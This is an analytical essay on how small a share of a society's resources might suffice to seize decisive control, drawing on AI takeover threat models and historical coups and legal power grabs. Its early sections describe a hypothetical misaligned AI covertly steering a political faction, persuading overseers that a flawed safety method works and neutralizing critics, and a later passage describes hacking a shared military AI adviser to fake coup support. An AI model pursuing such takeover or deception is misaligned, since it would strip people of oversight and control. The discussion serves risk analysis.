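# The resources needed to gain decisive influence over a civilization

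## What is the argument that control of a society can be gained cheaply?

Decisive influence over a society is enough control over its main decisions that others can no longer reverse it. Some dictators, conquerors and ruling parties have had it, and historians and political scientists have long asked how many soldiers and allies and how much money it takes to gain it. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now suggest that it might take only some compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems), a few positions in institutions, skill at persuasion, and access to computer systems, which together might be a tiny share of what the society owns or produces. If that is right, an AI system or a small group of people could take control while the figures for output, spending and deaths looked normal.

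These writers mostly have in mind a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who graded their answers, but no better at answering correctly. Or a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Neither failure hurt anyone, but the fear is that a far more capable system could pursue a wrong goal and resist correction.

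In the same survey, "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a slower route, in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough to escape control or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behavior first.

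The point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent a bad outcome, even if no harm is visible yet. The idea comes from *The date of AI Takeover* by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks this point matters more than the day an AI visibly rules. In one of his examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI but still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon have their own, and it is too late to persuade them of the danger. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that nobody can gather enough political support to slow them down. He adds that people may lose their influence over years rather than on a particular day.

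A society can pass the point of no return before anyone has decisive influence over it. In the example of the confined AI, it is already too late even though no machine controls anything yet. So pushing a society past that point might take few resources even if ruling it takes many.

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts it at just over $128 trillion for 2026, using International Monetary Fund forecasts published in October. AI forecasters have often used its growth as a measure. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative" AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed calling the arrival of advanced AI slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

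### Two effects, two delays

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to this measure. He argued that progress in AI leads both to faster growth and to a point of no return, when control is lost. The capabilities that cause the loss of control may be quite different from those that speed up the economy, and each set takes effect after its own delay.

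Let *g* be the date when the growth-producing capabilities arrive and *G* the delay before growth reflects them. Let *c* be the date when the control-taking capabilities arrive and *C* the delay before the point of no return. Control is lost before growth responds if *c* + *C* is less than *g* + *G*. Suppose both sets of capabilities arrive in the same year, growth takes five years to respond, and the political effect takes one. Anyone waiting for the growth figures would then be four years late. Kokotajlo claims only that the two sums need not match, and that anyone who expects them to match should give an argument for it.

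He gives several reasons why control might be lost before the whole world economy speeds up. Speeding up the economy means designing and testing new products, building factories and chip plants, and beating established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Regulation may slow all of this. Politics and war can move faster, and he notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. The skills needed to win in politics may also be easier to build than those needed to automate an economy.

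New AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheap later. Kokotajlo imagines a single very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and controls a political faction from behind the scenes. One copy is enough for that, but doing the work of a large part of the labor force would take an enormous number of copies. Running a million of them at that price would cost $365 trillion a year, nearly three times what the world produces. So there could be a period when running an AI to gain political control is affordable, even though replacing much of the labor force with it would be far too expensive.

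The essay's main reason for thinking a takeover would require fewer resources is that the AI would have few opponents to overcome. Kokotajlo writes that talk of robot armies overstates what an unaligned AI needs, because once it can "neutralize" its opponents, time is on its side. In 2020 he described those opponents as a tiny group of researchers and people who write blog posts. If the safety method used on the AI is defective, the AI has to persuade the people in charge that the method worked and that its critics are paranoid. Many respected people will already be saying so, and the AI can back them up.

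That picture of the opposition is out of date. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that a California law, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all now explicitly address loss of control. Silencing a few bloggers would no longer be enough. An AI might still persuade regulators that its safety method was sound, since Kokotajlo's example never depended on there being few critics. But it would have to persuade more people, some of whom would have a legal duty to check.

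AI systems have become far more capable since 2020, but world economic growth has not yet sped up. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that growth was 3.5% in 2025 and that the IMF expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Kokotajlo has said that by "noticeable" acceleration he means something like 9% a year or more. The IMF does mention AI, but as an investment boom that helps offset the damage from war in the Middle East. So far, AI's effect on the growth figures comes largely from spending on building it.

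Slow effects of this kind are normal for a big new technology. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, and that such a technology may even lower output at first. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten will.

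All of this supports a long *G*. None of it tells us anything about *C*, which nobody has observed. The argument needs both.

Kokotajlo calls his view a "strong opinion, lightly held", says that the arguments are not conclusive, and allows that the point of no return could arrive together with faster growth or years after it. In a later review of the essay he was somewhat firmer, writing that the point of no return will probably come before faster growth. He also reported that Christiano still expects growth first. Christiano's reason is that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so firms could deploy one generation and feel the economic effect before a substantially better one exists. This argues directly against a long *G*. The growth figures of 2026 do not yet support Christiano's argument, but they cannot rule it out for more capable systems.

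A different objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some usefulness should show up first. In the version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo replies that growth might accelerate only once AI has automated 30% of human tasks, and that by then it would not be surprising if at least one dangerous ability were among them. This is reasonable, but the 30% figure is only illustrative. He also concedes that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better signal than world output, because investors can react to a technology before it has spread.

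His historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and world growth picked up only around 1850. He warns against relying on the analogy, and it is also limited in what it supports. It supports the claim that control can change hands before growth takes off. It doesn't support the idea that this can happen unnoticed, because the people of the conquered countries did notice.

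### The argument in steps

Kokotajlo's essay is about which of two things happens first. A stronger claim is that taking power requires only a tiny share of a society's resources, and that the statistics would look normal throughout. His example of a million-dollar-a-day AI gives some support to this claim but does not establish it. The argument for the stronger claim is as follows.

1. Control of a society depends on a few inputs: compute, institutional positions, persuasion and access to computer systems.
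2. Enough of each input costs little compared with what the society produces.
3. What costs little leaves the aggregate statistics unchanged.
4. So control can pass to a new holder without the statistics showing it.

The first premise has some loose expert support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion, deception, evasion of oversight and the ability to make copies of oneself among the capabilities that could matter for loss of control. It also gives weight to how critical the systems around an AI are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. But experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. The report also stresses that an AI would have to use several of these abilities together, over a long period, while people tried to stop it. This is a problem for the second premise, which considers the resources needed for each input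 separately. Even if each of the four inputs takes few resources to obtain, it may be hard for one actor to have them all at the same time.

The third premise is easy to overlook because it sounds like arithmetic. A purchase of a few hundred million dollars is too small to show up in the accounts of the world economy, but its effects can be far larger than its price suggests.

British car production fell sharply in September 2025 after a cyber-attack on Jaguar Land Rover, according to the BBC's *UK growth slows after big fall in car production*. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2025), measured a 28.6% fall in motor vehicle output that month, partly due to restructuring at commercial vehicle plants. The fall took 0.17 percentage points off GDP, which shrank by 0.1% but would probably have grown slightly otherwise. An independent body estimated that the hack cost the British economy £1.9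 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, RTÉ reported. Nobody has published the attackers' budget, but it is hard to believe that they spent anything close to that.

So an act that takes few resources can move a national statistic, though how clearly the effect shows depends on the statistic. The attack is unmistakable in the monthly series for vehicles. Over the whole quarter, RTÉ reported, motor vehicles took only 0.06 percentage points off GDP, while the ONS revises its first estimate of quarterly growth by an average of 0.28 points over the following three years. Someone who had only the quarterly total would have had trouble telling the attack's effect from ordinary measurement error.

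The premise also fails in the other direction, since an expensive takeover might not change the economic totals. A new data center adds the same amount to output whether or not the AI inside it is loyal, and money that moves from one buyer to another need not change the sum. Large shifts can also occur with little change in the totals. The number of countries that account for 95% of global economic growth fell from 54 in April to the 32 reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), but the IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 moved by only a tenth of a percentage point between July and October.

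For the argument to work, its third premise has to be replaced with the claim that the taker's methods, and other people's reactions to them, leave production and daily life undisturbed. This is partly plausible, because a taker who hopes to inherit a working economy has good reason to keep it running, and persuasion or a quiet appointment doesn't interrupt production. But the taker does not choose whether others respond with resistance, sanctions or capital flight. Economists can measure whether past coups disturbed output, but they can't infer it from the price of a coup.

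Even with a better third premise, the conclusion is only about economic statistics. Reporters, courts, security services and rival politicians watch for other signs, so a change of power that didn't affect GDP could still be widely reported. The conclusion matters most to people who would rely on economic damage as a warning sign. For example, Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, and use economic impact as a proxy for severity. They leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain. A transfer of control that did no economic harm has no obvious place on such a scale.

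### Which resources count

How large a fraction of a society's resources does a taker need? People who disagree about this are often counting different things.

A taker's own resources are the people, money and equipment it brings to the attempt. Borrowed resources are the allies, soldiers and officials who go along with it without belonging to it. Captured resources are the revenue, forces and staff it gains by winning control. A coup is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. The plotters may have few units of their own, but they borrow the officers who obey them or stay in barracks, and if they succeed they capture the treasury and the rest of the army. In a self-coup, a leader who took office legally tries to keep or extend power illegally. The leader may bring almost no resources of their own, because the state already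 pays the police and clerks who carry out the orders.

Kokotajlo's imagined AI shows how much the choice matters. Its million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year, which is roughly 0.0003% of a gross world product of $128 trillion, or about one dollar in every 350,000. Adjusting world output for price differences between countries makes little difference here. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gave an adjusted total of about $223 trillion in April, which lowers the share to a little under 0.0002%.

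Suppose the faction this AI backs runs a government department with a budget of $100 billion, and the department's officials act on the AI's advice. Counting that budget raises the share of gross world product used to about 0.08%, more than 250 times the share for the AI alone. Now suppose the faction wins control of the United States. By Voronoi's figures, the American economy produces $32.64 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world total and some 90,000 times the cost of running the AI. No government commands its country's whole output, so the faction would capture at most that quarter. The same takeover therefore used 0.0003%, 0.08% or up to 25% of gross world product, depending on whether one counts only the AI's running cost, the department's budget as well, or the American economy too.

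The smallest of these figures is the one to use when judging whether anybody would notice the taker's spending. It is a poor guide to how hard the takeover is, because the difficulty is getting the officials to go along. The view that a taker needs more power than everyone else combined is much more plausible if borrowed resources count toward the taker's power than if only the taker's own do.

An AI's own resources are hard to define, because the company that runs the system pays for the electricity, owns the chips, and could switch them off. The calculation above treats the running cost as the AI's own because the AI brings that computing power to the attempt, but the computing power could also be considered borrowed from the start. The running cost also leaves out the resources needed to create the system. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of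 thinking, or less than $90 million a year if it thinks around the clock at human speed. To build it, though, the government first requisitioned every major computing center in the country.

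## How many people and how much money have coups needed?

A few soldiers have sometimes been enough to remove a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites three cases from political scientist Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and in Ghana, 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. Davidson and colleagues use these cases to argue that controlling a fraction of an army, perhaps an automated one, might be enough to take a state.

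Gabon had about half a million people at the time, so the 150 plotters were roughly one person in 3,300. Dahomey's 60 were about one in 40,000 of its 2.5 million people, and Ghana's ten were around one in a million of its 11 million. The plotters were a larger share of their armies. Gabon's army had only some hundreds of men, so 150 soldiers were a large part of it. Dahomey's had perhaps 2,000, of whom 60 would be 3%. Ghana's had about 10,000 in 1966, when 500 of them overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. If it was no smaller in 1981, ten soldiers were at most a thousandth of it.

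Two of these cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* dates the Gabon coup to February 1964 and lists it as a failure because outside forces restored the government, as Ruth First noted in her study of African coups. The coup in Ghana was led by Jerry Rawlings, a well-known former ruler who had headed a military government after a coup in 1979, so it does not show that ten unknown soldiers could have done the same.

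In a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin writes that plotters who can coordinate widely beforehand may not have to move any troops and can just announce that they have taken power. So a very small force on the street can mean that the plotters have very little support, or so much that they don't need more troops there.

### What the CIA spent in Iran and Guatemala

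Coup plotters rarely keep accounts, but the CIA recorded a budget for the 1953 coup in Iran. On 4 April 1953 its director approved $1 million, roughly $12 million in today's prices, for the agency's Tehran station to spend in any way that would bring down the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq. The figure comes from *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*, a secret CIA history written in March 1954 by Donald Wilber, who was one of the operation's chief planners, according to the National Security Archive (2000). The final cost is unclear. Corrigan wrote a later internal history, *The Battle for Iran*, without most of the correspondence about the operation, because the agency had destroyed it in 1962.

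Iran's army had 125,000 men, and the plotters sent two trucks of soldiers. Another internal CIA history describes the attempt. Just before midnight on 15 August 1953, a colonel named Nassiri set out to arrest the prime minister, Mossadeq, at his home, but troops loyal to Mossadeq surrounded and arrested Nassiri. The other leading plotters lost their nerve. A general who was supposed to capture the army chief's headquarters turned back when he saw troops around the building. The Shah, Iran's monarch, who had signed the order dismissing Mossadeq, flew to Baghdad.

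Four days later the plotters won with hardly any soldiers of their own. On the morning of 19 August, weightlifters, wrestlers and acrobats led a crowd in Tehran. The Rashidian brothers, Iranian allies of the CIA, had almost certainly organized them. Clerics had stirred up the city's poor southern districts. Security forces watched as the crowd wrecked the offices of a pro-Mossadeq newspaper. By 11:30 the military had apparently decided that Mossadeq was finished, and truckloads of pro-Shah soldiers were driving through the streets. By the afternoon they held the radio station. The CIA historian writes that the Iranian army had a long tradition of waiting to see who controlled the streets before acting.

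The million dollars therefore understates what the coup took. The operation also depended on a king with a constitutional claim to dismiss his prime minister, on the clergy, and on officers who had grown up regarding the king as a symbol of patriotism. American military attachés thought that probably more than 99% of those officers would obey him if he gave the order, a loyalty the CIA could not have bought for a million dollars.

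Writers disagree about whether the coup against Mossadeq was American or Iranian. MERIP (2000), a publisher of research on the Middle East, takes Wilber's history as proof that the CIA planned and executed it, with some British help. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count it as an Iranian coup because Iranians ultimately removed Mossadeq and the CIA played a supporting role. On MERIP's account, the CIA borrowed nearly everyone who acted in Tehran, whereas on Powell and Thyne's, Iranian plotters borrowed the CIA's money.

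The CIA built a small army to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence company, puts it at 480 men under an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, in four groups of between 60 and 198. They were too few to beat the Guatemalan military, so they relied on frightening it. Aircraft dropped soda cans full of dynamite, which were loud but did little damage. The State Department's index to its records of the operation also lists a "Guatemalan Army defection program". Arbenz resigned in June 1954, after his own officers had turned against him. An invasion by exiles is not strictly a coup, but here too the outcome depended on what the regular army chose to do.

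This operation was expensive by Guatemalan standards. At a planning meeting in September 1953, the CIA's deputy director wanted to raise the budget estimate to $3 million. An American diplomat later put the cost at $20 million in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Arbenz had told the American ambassador that his government had a $70 million budget to meet, according to a telegram in a collection at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The operation therefore cost between 4% and 29% of the Guatemalan state's annual budget. Its share of national output would be lower, since a state spends only part of what its country produces. Still, $20 million was trivial for the United States, and few groups inside Guatemala could have raised it.

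### Why a few soldiers can be enough

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects two views of coups. Edward Luttwak's well-known handbook treats a coup as a kind of battle, which the faster and more skillful side wins, while other writers treat it as an election among officers. Singh uses data on coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviews with officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains the theory clearly.

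Both sides in a coup want to govern the country, and neither wants to ruin it in a civil war, so officers try hard not to shoot at each other. Those whom Singh interviewed were also unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. An officer is safest joining the side that will win, which will be the side that most other officers join. So he has to guess what they will do while they guess what he will do. His own opinion of the president has little effect on his choice, as most of the officers told Singh.

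This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is to do what they expect the others to do. That is why plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh thinks they should use the broadcast to announce that the coup has already succeeded and that the important commanders have joined it, rather than to air their grievances. If enough officers believe this, it becomes true, which Singh calls "making a fact". A general can do this more easily than a captain because he has more connections and credibility, and in Singh's data coups by senior officers succeed more often.

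Having more force is not enough without this belief. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost.

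How sure does an officer have to be before he switches sides? Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a simple set of payoffs. Someone who joins a successful coup gains a benefit *b*, someone who joins a failed one pays a cost *k*, and someone who stays out gets zero. If *p* is the probability that the coup succeeds, joining is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*k*. This is more than zero when

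*p* > *k* / (*b* + *k*).

Suppose an officer values the promotion he would get at 2 and the prison sentence he risks at −6. Then he joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of succeeding, because 6 / (2 + 6) = 0.75.

In real coups staying out is also risky, since the winners may purge officers who did not help them. Suppose being purged is worth −4 to this officer. Staying out is now worth −4*p*, and he joins when 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) is greater than −4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 50%. The threat of a purge has lowered the chance of success he needs before joining from 75% to 50%, without the plotters recruiting another soldier or paying anyone.

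Suppose there are ten such officers, each with a unit of the same size, and a coup succeeds if at least five join. If each officer is sure that the others will join, all ten join. If each is sure that the others will stay out, none do. The units and grievances can be the same in both cases, but the officers' beliefs about each other differ. A group of ten men might therefore change the outcome by making a convincing announcement.

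Baker and colleagues work out which outcome to expect. Their model is a "global game", in which each person has a slightly different private estimate of how strong the regime is. An officer who is exactly undecided can't tell whether his colleagues are more optimistic or more pessimistic than he is. When the private estimates are very accurate, he treats every level of support, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. He therefore gives a coup that needs a quarter of the army a 75% chance of success, and one that needs half the army a 50% chance. So the officer in the example would join a coup that needed up to a quarter of the army if he had no purge to fear, and up to half if he did.

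*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that who takes part in a coup matters much more than how many do. In this model, a person's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra people add nothing. Sixty paratroopers who can reach the president would then count for more than far more soldiers in distant barracks. Capozza also expects undecided officers to join early, because the losers will be purged. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters in this model, but only until people fear the new junta so much that it isn't worth joining.

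Iran doesn't fit this model neatly. The crowd of 19 August had no command and few arms, yet the CIA historian considers its size and fervor critical in bringing the military over to the Shah. The model and this account can be reconciled if the crowd mattered as a signal to the officers. It could not have beaten the army, but every officer in Tehran could see it and knew that the others could too.

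Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology and to civilians. In July 1944, German officers plotting against Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once people knew that Hitler had survived the bomb, this wasn't credible, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while he lived. In February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of Tokyo, and some undecided officers were beginning to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rebellion, and nobody important could support it any longer. Both cases can be described as coordination, since everyone expected everyone else to obey Hitler or the emperor, but those expectations had built up over many years and a small group with a radio transmitter could not easily replace them.

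Broadcasting a claim of victory may matter less than it used to. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, much as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messaging, but the coup collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them, as The Strategy Bridge's reviewer points out. Singh's statistics don't settle the matter either. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, notes that coups by generals may succeed more often simply because generals command more hard power.

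### Who gets to attempt a coup

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded, which they define as the plotters holding power for at least seven days. De Bruin's three cases are famous because they are extreme, and we can't tell from a list of the smallest forces that won how many forces of that size lost.

Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumors, so groups that the police caught in advance don't lower the success rate. Baker and colleagues use a different dataset, covering 1950 to 2021, that includes conspiracies. They count 839 cases in which a country had at least one coup attempt or plot in a given year, and 376 of these, or 45%, involved a success. All 198 cases labeled as conspiracies failed, but these seem to be plots that the authorities stopped before anyone acted, which could not have succeeded whatever their size. If so,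 they don't show that tiny coups never work, even though the paper treats them as attacks with very low participation. Excluding the conspiracies raises the success rate to 59%, so the rate depends a good deal on whether one counts from the start of the plot or the start of the attempt.

Even a success rate of one half is not the chance that an arbitrary group of soldiers would have, because, as Capozza points out, plotters choose their moment. They wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the rate reflects how much risk they will accept more than how weak governments are. In the formula for the undecided officer, if plotters act as soon as *p* reaches *k* / (*b* + *k*), they will succeed about that often, and a rate of one half means that they value winning about as much as they fear losing. Officers who never saw a good enough chance are missing from the data.

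Powell and Thyne also leave out attempts by outsiders, such as popular uprisings and mercenary raids, because a coup by definition comes from within the state. They exclude seizures of power by sitting leaders as well. Everyone in their 457 cases therefore started with a position inside the state, and a 50% success rate for colonels and ministers can't be used to estimate the chances of someone who has neither troops nor office.

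The attempts also cluster in certain kinds of country. Africa had 169 of the 457 and Europe had 12. In the data that Baker and colleagues use, the regimes that fell to coups had lasted less than 6 years on average, compared with about 17 in years without a coup. The LSE student project *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* found that the military's influence in government was the best predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. A plotter already has much of what he needs where soldiers take part in governing.

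Established democracies see few coups or even attempts. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. This is the mechanism Singh describes, working in the government's favor. An officer who is certain that nobody will follow him has no reason to move, even if he commands a division. Baker and colleagues estimate that democracy and wealth mainly make a coup less attractive, with no clear effect on the regime's ability to survive one. That result is partly built into their model, which assumes that attempts happen whenever the benefits are positive, however strong the regime is, so it doesn't show that a rich democracy would be easy to overthrow if somebody tried.

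The figure of ten soldiers counts only the plotters' own resources, and it understates even those, because the state had trained and paid the soldiers. The rest of the Ghanaian army, about a thousand times as many people, stood aside. Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why other forces may fail to intervene, including fear of bloodshed, pressure on key people, and confusion about what is happening until it is too late. None of these need cost the plotters much money. But the plotters do need an army whose officers will hesitate, and a small group can't count on finding one.

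Coup plotters can quickly gain control of the state's resources. The plotters who overthrew Mossadeq in Iran began with two trucks. Within two days of his fall, the new chief of staff had ordered battalions to Tehran from four cities, nearly 1,800 men in all.

An AI system, or a few people working with one, would have to get officers to stand aside without having an officer's rank or reputation. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A handful of officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. This would work like Singh's broadcast but be more dangerous, because each officer would hear the message privately from a source he trusted. The plotters would still have to stop officers from learning that the message was false, which the rebels in Turkey could not do. The scenario also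 assumes that the plotters already hold military positions and have access to restricted hacking tools.

If robots replaced soldiers and obeyed a single person, that person would not need to persuade any officers, so the number of people in a coup could fall to one. This would require AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and armies would have to choose to deploy it widely. The coup would still depend on more than one person's resources, because the state would already have paid for the robots.

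## Can a state be captured through a few legal offices?

A leader who takes office legally starts with a staff that already follows his orders. If a few offices control the rest, holding them might be enough to capture a state.

The exact powers differ from country to country, but these are the offices that matter most.

| Office | What its holder can order | What its holder can block |
|---|---|---|
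| Head of government | Appointments, new bills and, in many countries, emergency measures | Reforms and inquiries that need the cabinet's approval |
| Interior ministry and police | Arrests, raids, guards on public buildings | Protests and opposition meetings |
| Prosecutors | Charges against opponents | Charges against allies |
| Constitutional court | The end of a law and, in some countries, of a presidency | Any law that breaks the constitution |
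| Election authority | The voter register, the count, the official result | Candidates and complaints |
| Central broadcaster | What most people hear first | Opponents' access to a mass audience |

None of these people can do much alone. The police can arrest an opposition leader, but a judge can release him. A court can annul a law, but it has no troops to send if the government ignores the ruling. In Poland in 2017, for example, the government tried to take control of the courts with three bills, but the president vetoed two of them after protests (Scheppele 2018, *Autocratic Legalism*).

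To capture a state through a few legal offices, a person or group needs a position from which they can fill or overrule the other offices. In Germany in 1933, this was command of the police in Prussia, the largest German state. In Hungary in 2010, it was two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

### Germany, January to March 1933

On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, Wilhelm Frick as interior minister and Hermann Göring as a minister without a department. Conservatives held the remaining posts, and Franz von Papen, the vice-chancellor who had arranged the deal, expected them to control Hitler.

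Frick's post was weaker than it sounds, because the German states ran their own police. Göring's second post, as head of Prussia's interior ministry, mattered more, because Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's people and a police force of roughly 50,000. That post was open to him only because Papen, as chancellor, had removed Prussia's elected government by emergency decree in July 1932.

On 17 February Göring told the Prussian police to use their guns freely against the left and promised to protect officers who did. On 22 February he began enrolling about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, who could make arrests. Most came from the SA and SS, the Nazi party's paramilitary forces, whose members had been brawling in the streets a month earlier.

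On the night of 27 February someone set fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. It also allowed the national government to take over any German federal state that failed to keep order. The police arrested thousands of Communists within days.

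The Nazis took 43.9% of the vote in the election of 5 March, still short of a majority, but with their nationalist allies they had 340 of the 647 seats. Over the next few days the government used the decree to install its own commissioners in the states it didn't yet control. It often sent them to end disorder that SA crowds had created. Bavaria was the last state to be taken over, on 9 March.

The Enabling Act, which came to a vote on 23 March, let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. It needed the support of two-thirds of the members present. In a full house that would have been 432 votes, 92 more than the government had. But all 81 Communists were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing. With 538 members voting, two-thirds was 359, so Göring's police had cut the government's shortfall from 92 votes to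 19.

The Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties supplied the missing votes while SA men stood in and around the hall. The act passed by 444 to 94, and only Social Democrats voted against it. A boycott might have stopped it, since two-thirds of all members had to attend, but the Reichstag had just changed its rules to count members absent without an excuse as present. Hitler had been chancellor for 52 days. Nobody inside Germany reversed the result, so his influence was decisive in the full sense until foreign armies ended it in 1945.

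### What stood behind the three posts

The Nazis held only three cabinet posts, but they also had a mass party and a paramilitary force, the SA. In November 1932 they had won 33.1% of the vote, or 11.7 million votes, more than any other party. The SA had around 400,000 men, about one German in 165, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000. Göring could therefore recruit auxiliary policemen from a large number of loyal men, whereas a minister without a party would have had to find them elsewhere.

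The two chancellors before Hitler are a good comparison because they held similar offices but had no mass party. Papen had Hindenburg's trust, emergency decrees and, from July 1932, the Prussian police. In September the Reichstag voted against him by 512 to 42. At the start of December an army officer told the cabinet about a war game in which soldiers and police could not keep order against the Nazis and the Communists at once, and Papen had to leave office. His successor, Kurt von Schleicher, a general who served as his own defense minister, lasted less than two months.

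But the Nazis' following had not been enough either. In August 1932, soon after they won 37% of the vote, Hitler demanded the chancellorship and Hindenburg refused. Hitler had a larger share of the vote then than when he became chancellor in January 1933, and almost as large a paramilitary force, but he still couldn't take the state without Hindenburg and Papen's help. They let him in partly because they wanted his voters behind a conservative government, so his following helped him get the offices as well as making them useful.

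The Nazis also relied heavily on the existing police and army, which a count of three posts leaves out. Most Prussian policemen had served a democratic government until the previous summer, but they obeyed Göring, and the army did not intervene.

### Czechoslovakia, February 1948

The Communists in Czechoslovakia started from a similar position. They had won 38% of the vote in the free election of 1946, so their leader, Klement Gottwald, was prime minister of a coalition. They also held the interior ministry, under Václav Nosek, and the ministry of information.

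In February 1948 Nosek replaced eight senior police officers in Prague with Communists. On 13 February a majority of the cabinet told him to reverse this, and he ignored them. On 20 February, 12 of the 26 ministers resigned in protest, hoping that President Edvard Beneš would refuse their resignations or call an early election. They miscalculated, because the other 14 stayed and Gottwald still had a government.

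The Communists then turned to their other resources. The party had more than a million members in a country of about 12 million. It armed a workers' militia, set up "action committees" that forced opponents out of offices and newspapers, and on 24 February held a one-hour general strike that some 2.5 million people joined. The defense minister, General Ludvík Svoboda, sympathized with the Communists and kept the army in its barracks. Beneš, who feared civil war and Soviet intervention, accepted the resignations on 25 February and appointed the ministers Gottwald wanted.

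Nearly every formal step was legal. The police ministry mattered because it let the Communists defy the cabinet without immediate penalty, but Beneš probably would not have given way to Nosek and a few police chiefs if there had been no militia, strike or Soviet Union.

### Hungary from 2010

An elected leader can also capture a state slowly, without a militia, by weakening the checks on his power one at a time through votes or decrees that he can present as the will of the voters. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) calls this executive aggrandizement and contrasts it with the self-coup, which happens all at once. It counts five self-coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger, while aggrandizement became more common.

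Scheppele's narrower term, autocratic legalism, covers leaders who use an election victory and legal change to serve an illiberal agenda, and who intend to stay in office indefinitely. Nobody can observe that intention directly, so she looks for a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader.

Hungary is her main case. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. Parliament had one chamber and could change the constitution with a single two-thirds vote, so about 2.7 million votes gave one party the legal power to rewrite every other institution's rules. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2024) call this route legislative capture, as distinct from plebiscitary override, in which a leader uses referendums to get around the other institutions, and from power grabs by the executive alone.

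Turkey had a referendum of this kind in 2010. According to Bermeo, it let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law then put the justice minister in charge of appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

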